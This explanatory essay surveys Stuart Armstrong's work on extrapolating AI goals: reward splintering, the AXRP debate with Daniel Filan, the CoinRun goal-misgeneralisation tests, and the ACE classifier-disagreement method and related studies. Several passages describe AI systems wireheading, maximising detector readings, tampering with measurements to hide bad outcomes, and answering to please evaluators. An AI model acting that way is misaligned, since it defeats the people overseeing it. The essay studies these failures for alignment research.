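The first factor is zero in any situation with the maximum reward, so the robot gets no penalty however improbable it is, and the AI has no reason to prefer the human. If the AI finds a robot that scores 2, above the training maximum, the first factor turns negative and the product becomes +20.7, which turns the penalty for improbability into a bonus.

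Armstrong says that adding a multiple of the penalty to the reward could also work. If the penalty is the product, the gap remains. Adding log Q itself, multiplied by a constant a, closes the gap for any positive a, because the happy human then scores higher than the equally rewarded robot. But the robot scores higher than a sad human only when a is below about 0.054, and the training data doesn't determine a.

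Armstrong himself worries that the product is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. Everything the AI does after training falls outside the training period, and people who lack some feature that everyone in the training set shared would lower it. He proposes letting chosen features such as time vary freely, or adding robots to the training data as negative examples. Designers could also tell a medical AI trained on healthy patients that digestion and brain activity can occur without each other, and that brain activity matters more. Each of these exemptions relies on someone knowing what people care about. In Armstrong's example, an AI learns from airport taxi rides in which every passenger survived and every taxi was yellow, so it has no reason to rank survival above the taxi's colour.

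### A value that flips when the blockchain grows

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the case of the Bitcoin blockchain's length, a feature that is always new and matters to nobody. The blockchain is the shared record of Bitcoin transactions, and it reaches a new length almost every day. Filan wants his bank balance to be high. The evidence so far fits "high always" and "high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then low" equally well. Beyond that length, the second candidate reward is the first with its sign reversed. No outcome is good under both, and averaging them with equal weights gives zero, so the AI would stop caring about his balance. But it can't ignore all new features, because another one might be that somebody has turned off everyone's consciousness.

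Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but thought few of the possible extensions are worth considering. He said the AI only needs to work out why Filan wants the money, and the link between the balance and the blockchain is then an empirical question. Filan replied that those underlying values could also change with the blockchain.

Armstrong also argued that a rule that mentions the blockchain is more complex, though he didn't want to rely on that. He added that if Filan's preference were going to flip, there should be some trace of it beforehand, such as talk of cashing out. Other human values don't suddenly invert for no reason, and people would tend to say no if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse at a given block. Finally, odd candidates tend to cancel out, since for each one in which a value vanishes there is another in which it doubles.

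That pair does cancel, because 0 and 2 average to 1. Armstrong also paired reversal with doubling, which doesn't quite cancel, because −1 and 2 average to 0.5. To cancel, reversal has to be paired with tripling. Any such pair cancels only if both members have equal weight. With equal weights, "high always" and its reversal average to 0, and the AI is indifferent to the balance. If "high always" has a weight of 0.9 and its reversal 0.1, the average is 0.8 and the AI still pursues a high balance.

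So the result depends entirely on the weights, which amount to a prior, a judgement about which values are plausible before seeing the evidence. Filan suggested this, and Armstrong said he would get the prior from complexity and from the pattern of other human values. But a value's complexity depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, as with temperature and distance from a standard temperature. The pattern of other values has the same weakness as the original evidence, since "all human values flip at that length" also fits the record. Expecting a flip to leave traces in earlier behaviour assumes that people foresee changes in what they want.

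Asking people about reversals provides new evidence, but Armstrong himself has argued that nobody can infer people's values from observations without assumptions about how their statements relate to their values. He would write some of these assumptions in by hand, including a rule against random reversals, and have the AI look for the extension that best satisfies all the criteria together. This may well work, but the programmers would then be supplying the prior.

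Armstrong compared the puzzle to the problem of induction, and physicists also need a prior. But a physicist who expects emeralds to turn blue on a certain date will find out on that date whether they do. An AI that has extended a value wrongly may get no such correction unless people can still object.

### Videos of happy humans

Armstrong thinks people worry too much about choosing among candidate rewards and too little about whether the right one is among them. Most machine-learning systems produce a single candidate, and ensembles produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but only by starting with a prior, which he called "a bit of a cheat". Filan replied that one still has to filter out the crazy ones. That's a fair point, because a list of every possible reward would include the right one but be useless, so Armstrong needs a short list that still includes it.

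Armstrong's test case is an AI trained on videos of happy people. The AI could be rewarded for more happy humans or for more videos of them. The video reward always fits the training data perfectly, since videos are what the AI saw. Armstrong conjectures that for an AI with a good model of the world, "actual happy humans" ranks close behind. Such an AI already has reason to believe that people exist and are sometimes happy, which explains the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. If he is right, programmers could define human happiness largely by giving examples of it. He said on AXRP that he strongly believed this but had not proved it.

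An AI that had both candidates could be conservative between them, filling much of the universe with videos while also making people happy. How much it did for people would depend on the weight it gave each candidate. If it divides its resources to maximise a weighted sum of logarithms, each candidate gets a share equal to its weight. Making humans happy would then get 40 per cent of the resources at a weight of 0.4, and a billionth at a weight of a billionth.

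Weights that small are unlikely when there are only two serious candidates. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), for example, tested an agent on a platform game where the goal could be either the coin or the right-hand end of the level. But one reader objected that a detailed world-model contains exponentially many hypotheses, which would make the weight on happy humans exponentially small. Another answered that "happy humans" also has exponentially many variants. The reply was that this helps only if the extra dimensions are irrelevant to happiness, since each relevant dimension makes the whole space grow much faster than the part where humans are happy.

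*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem relevant to choosing between the two candidates. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. If nobody has measured the sunshine, its trainers can't check its answers about sunshine directly. The AI may learn to report what it believes or to give whatever answer the evaluator would accept, and these answers can match throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

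The theorem concerns what feedback can guarantee, not how highly the right candidate ranks, so it does not refute Armstrong's conjecture. But he also said that people could simply tell a hesitating AI to choose the humans over the videos. If they do so by rewarding behaviour that looks right, the theorem gives reason to doubt that this would work.

Armstrong has two ideas that don't rely on such feedback alone. The first is to have the AI model the objects around it separately from its detectors' readings of them. The objects and the readings always agreed in training, so "maximise my readings" was a possible reward. When the AI considers situations where they differ, the reward splinters, which warns it of possible wireheading. The second is a formula that would recognise wireheading without examining values much, and he put the odds that a good enough one exists at 40 per cent. It would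 use the fact that a wireheading AI seizes something small, its own measuring system, while the real goal concerns a much larger part of the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes wireheading in the same terms. Size alone won't be enough, though, because an AI assigned to repair one sensor has a small but proper goal, while an AI that fills the universe with videos has a large but wrong one.

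## Experiments in generating candidate goals

An AI has to come up with two possible meanings of its goal before it can hedge between them or ask people to pick one. Armstrong and his colleagues at Aligned AI first tried this with image classifiers. Armstrong said on AXRP that image classification has no special relevance to alignment, but that by then they needed practical experience to take the theory further.

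The simplest task in these experiments uses stacked pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 above another 0 has the label "zero", and a 1 above another 1 has the label "one". Hundreds of features could explain the labels, because every piece of every digit predicts the label equally well, including the upper-left curve of the top zero. People see only two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but nothing in the labelled images shows which pieces belong together.

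A program can use unlabelled images to learn which features vary separately. If it sees many images with a 0 above a 1, or a 1 above a 0, it can learn that the curves of the top digit still go together while the top and bottom digits vary separately. That leaves two useful candidates, classifying by the top digit or by the bottom digit. If the new images instead swapped the left halves of the top digits, the program would need different candidates. Armstrong said this insight came from doing the experiments. It suggests how an AI could get the short list of candidates he wants without starting from every rule that fits the training data. But the list covers only the separations that appear in the new data. If all the new images had matching digits, as the training images did, the program would have no reason to distinguish top from bottom.

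In 2022 the company published a harder version in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, smiling faces always say "HAPPY" and non-smiling faces always say "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations. The program has to produce one classifier that uses the expression and another that uses the text. It can then ask a person about an image whose expression and text conflict. One answer is enough to choose between the two classifiers, because they disagree about every such image. Choosing among eight candidates would take at least three yes-or-no answers.

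Armstrong thought of the faces as a toy model of wireheading. An AI that is rewarded for "happy" images and learns to edit the text can get the reward by writing "HAPPY" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. He also acknowledged that looking for exactly two classifiers was a human judgement. The benchmark's designers knew which two features mattered and made sure the unlabelled images separated them.

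### CoinRun

The next experiment moved from classifying pictures to playing the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the far left of a level containing lava, moving monsters and one coin. It gets a reward only for reaching the coin. The level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or reaches the 1,000-step limit.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward. They then tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. This is a test for goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To define it formally, let R be the intended reward, E the training levels and E′ the test levels, and let π_R be a policy that earns as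 much R as possible. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if there is another reward S such that

π ≈ π_S ≈ π_R on E, but π ≈ π_S ≉ π_R on E′.

In CoinRun, S is the reward for reaching the right-hand end. Taken literally, the definition is too broad because S can be anything. An agent that jumped into the lava in every new level would meet it, because S could reward coins in the old levels and lava in the new ones. Excluding such cases requires something like Armstrong's restriction to natural refactorings.

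The standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but it may simply have run into the coin while moving right. To check, Armstrong and colleagues wrote a baseline policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The standard agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could easily come from having learned to avoid lava and monsters. In one level it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

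The other two agents used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After training on the ordinary levels, ACE explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward, moving mostly right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. It compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

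An agent that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. The last agent used one bit of human help. A person chose between two pictures, each showing a high score on one of the candidates. After the person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on test levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward instead of the real one. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

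Armstrong and colleagues call this more than a four-fold improvement, based on gains over the baseline of 16.20 points against 3.63. The success rate itself rose by about a fifth. The ACE agents also had access to test levels that the standard agent never saw. An extra 100,000 steps is very little next to 200 million, but a fairer comparison would have let the standard agent practise on the same levels with "go right" as its reward. A score for an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins would also help show how many of the remaining failures, 28 per cent of levels, come from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from falling into lava.

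The agent's behaviour is more convincing than the percentages. In the level where the standard agent gets stuck against the wall, the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another level, the standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin. Both differences are what one would expect if the goal itself had changed.

The success of averaging is less informative, because an agent can easily earn both rewards by visiting the coin and the right-hand end in the same level.

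### Training two classifiers to disagree

In 2023 ACE was proprietary, and the CoinRun paper didn't explain how ACE arrived at its two rewards. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later described a version of the method for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers about images or text. The paper doesn't cover games, so it doesn't show exactly what was run on CoinRun.

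The method is meant for complete spurious correlation, where the intended concept and an unintended one agree on every labelled example. Many earlier methods for correcting a classifier don't work in this case, because they rely on finding labelled exceptions and giving them extra weight. An example of such an exception is a photograph of a cow on a beach in a collection where most cows stand on grass.

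ACE trains two classifiers on the same labels. They start with different random settings, so they will differ slightly on new cases, and ACE amplifies some of those differences. The engineers have to choose a minimum for the mix rate, which is the share of new, unlabelled cases on which the two concepts disagree. If there are 1,000 unlabelled photographs of birds and the assumed minimum is 0.1, ACE looks for 100 cases of disagreement, 50 in each direction.

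ACE calculates the probability of each kind of disagreement for every photograph. If the first classifier gives a photograph a 40 per cent chance of showing a waterbird and the second gives it 70 per cent, the probability of "first no, second yes" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and that of "first yes, second no" is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. For each kind of disagreement, ACE selects the 50 photographs with the highest probability. It then trains the classifiers as if those disagreements were correct, which makes both classifiers more confident. The other 900 photographs have no effect on this step. ACE repeats the selection in small batches as the classifiers change, and gradually raises the minimum from zero.

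Confidence matters because it pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" away from clusters of similar cases. If photographs of waterbirds form one cluster and photographs of land birds another, the boundary should end up in the gap between them. This helps only if human concepts also have their boundaries in such gaps, which is plausible for birds but less so for honour, where disputed cases may be as common as clear ones.

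ACE differs from two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, in that it makes the classifiers disagree only on selected cases. DivDis pushes the two classifiers towards statistical independence, so that one classifier's answer gives no information about the other's. Independent concepts disagree on half the cases if each applies to half of them, but on only 18 per cent (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) if each applies to 90 per cent. DivDis therefore suits one mix rate, which depends on how common the concepts are. D-BAT pushes the classifiers to disagree about every unlabelled case, which suits concepts that always disagree. On ordinary photographs of birds, it would penalise two correct classifiers, one identifying the bird and the other the background, for agreeing about a duck on a lake.

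Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE doesn't penalise the correct pair of concepts as long as each kind of disagreement is at least as common as the assumed minimum. Suppose the assumed minimum is 50 photographs of waterbirds on land. If there are at least 50, two perfect classifiers can meet the minimum without a mistake. If there are only 30, ACE has to include 20 photographs on which the concepts agree, and it trains one of the classifiers to get each of them wrong. The guarantee is useful but weak, because other pairs of classifiers may do just as well. Ordinary training satisfies the same guarantee, even though it doesn't look for a second concept at all.

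### How well the published method works

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets with complete correlation. One pairs a handwritten 0 with a picture of a car and a 1 with a picture of a truck. Another uses celebrity photographs, and its labelled set contains only blond women and dark-haired men. They varied the true mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how well the two classifiers recovered both concepts.

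ACE with an assumed minimum mix rate of 0.1 did best when the true rate was also 0.1. With an assumed minimum of 0.5, it did best at true rates of 0.5 and above but poorly below that. DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as their designs would suggest. These results support the explanation of why the methods differ. They also show that ACE still needs a good guess about the mix rate in the new data.

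The two directions of disagreement can also differ in frequency. In the celebrity photographs at a mix rate of 0.5, one kind of mismatch makes up 49 per cent of the unlabelled cases and the other only 1 per cent, so an even split would set far too high a quota for the rare kind. For the three less artificial datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore used a version that picks the strongest disagreements regardless of direction.

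They also ran a test on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. Bird type and background are only partly correlated in this test, because the labelled set includes some birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives average accuracy on the bird, average accuracy on the background, and accuracy on the bird in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background (the worst group). The ± figures show the spread of the worst-group results.

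| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

The worst-group results don't clearly separate ACE from DivDis, because their spreads overlap. The difference on backgrounds is much larger, at nearly 18 points. It is also more relevant to concept extrapolation, because a choice of candidate goals requires both classifiers to be good, even if someone who wants only a bird classifier may not care whether the second has learned anything sensible.

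In the two ACE rows, lowering the assumed minimum from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the worst-group score by 17 points and leaves ACE barely ahead of standard training. One way to choose the minimum is to train ACE repeatedly with increasing values and track its error on held-out data, which should stay level until the minimum exceeds the true mix rate. The method gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images but only a moderate one on real photographs. Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off ad hoc, and they set it using test results and information about the true mix rate, which an engineer facing a new situation would not have.

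### Tampered measurements

ACE's most alignment-relevant test closely resembles the carbon-dioxide detector example in the discussion of Goodhart's law. A language model learns to predict whether an outcome is good from cases where all the measurements are trustworthy. It must then tell real successes from fake ones in harder, untrusted cases, where an agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. About 10 per cent of the untrusted cases are fakes.

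Daniels and colleagues assume that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The two concepts, "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good", can therefore disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome isn't, so ACE searches only for those cases. The classifier that answers "no" in them must be the one tracking the outcome, so no person has to choose between the classifiers.

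The test used two tasks, one about guarding a diamond in a vault and one about generated stories, and scores were averaged over eight runs. ACE beat DivDis and two simple baselines on both tasks. On the diamond task, it came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the stories, the best method scored 0.961 and ACE was further behind.

The winning method learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another, as they might after a botched attempt at tampering. ACE didn't use the measurements on the untrusted cases, so it might still work against an agent careful enough to leave no contradictions, but Daniels and colleagues didn't test that. The language models were also small, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

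### From two concepts to many

Every experiment in the 2025 paper trains exactly two classifiers, and the main tests use two concepts that people had chosen in advance. The formalism allows more, but the number of ways to disagree grows quickly, from 2 for two yes-or-no concepts to 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 for ten. With 1,000 unlabelled cases, a minimum mix rate of 0.1 gives 100 cases of disagreement, so an even split would leave less than one case for each kind. Picking the strongest disagreements regardless of direction avoids the need for a split, but 100 cases still can't include every kind.

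In the main tests, Daniels and colleagues also used the true test labels to work out which classifier had learned which concept. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the right concept is among the candidates, but in practice somebody would have to identify it from a few labelled cases. That should be easy with accurate classifiers and two familiar concepts. It gets harder when the classifiers make mistakes or the second one has learned something nobody can name.

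The second possibility is a limitation that Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. Two classifiers can fit the labelled data and meet the requirement to disagree by using an irrelevant feature, such as image brightness in the bird photographs. A person choosing between them might then want neither. The unlabelled data narrow the candidates to features that vary, which doesn't exclude brightness.

Methods of this kind also need data from the new situation before they can be used there. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, objects that engineers may not know in advance where they will use a system. The requirement is especially awkward for an agent, which may have to act to collect the data. Trying 50 ways to run a hospital could harm patients, unlike exploring 50 levels of CoinRun.

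Yunis's doctoral thesis tests a way to generate varied candidate goals without any data from the new situation, even unlabelled images. One experiment used the same pairing of digits with cars and trucks as ACE. Ordinary networks classify these images by the digit and ignore the vehicle. Yunis trained a series of networks, each barred from using the most important directions in the weights of the earlier ones. The later networks relied on the vehicle so heavily that swapping it for the other kind raised their error rate above 60 per cent.

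This method gave no clear advantage on larger image networks, so Yunis tried penalising networks for representing images in similar ways. Groups of networks trained this way reached 35.7 per cent accuracy when transferred to a new set of images with 100 categories, compared with 29.8 per cent for groups that differed only in their random starting points.

The gain disappeared when Yunis trained small language models on simple stories and tested them on the simplified English edition of Wikipedia. Groups with random starting points had an average prediction error of 7.68. The best of many attempts to encourage variety scored 7.65, a difference within the spread of the results. The similarity penalty had changed the models' internal representations without making their predictions differ usefully. Rewarding different predictions directly didn't help either. Yunis suspects that the methods cannot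 distinguish different predictions that are right from those that are wrong, which is close to ACE's problem with irrelevant features.

Yunis didn't test ACE, DivDis or D-BAT, and he measured how well groups of models predicted new text, not whether each model had learned a separate concept. The results therefore don't show that ACE would fail on large language models, but they are a reason not to assume that success with pictures will carry over to them.

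*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Anthropic's language model Claude on ethical dilemmas resembling a test improved its behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own dilemmas generalised better. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) likewise reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither tests Armstrong's method, which would require generating rival interpretations of a goal and choosing between them.
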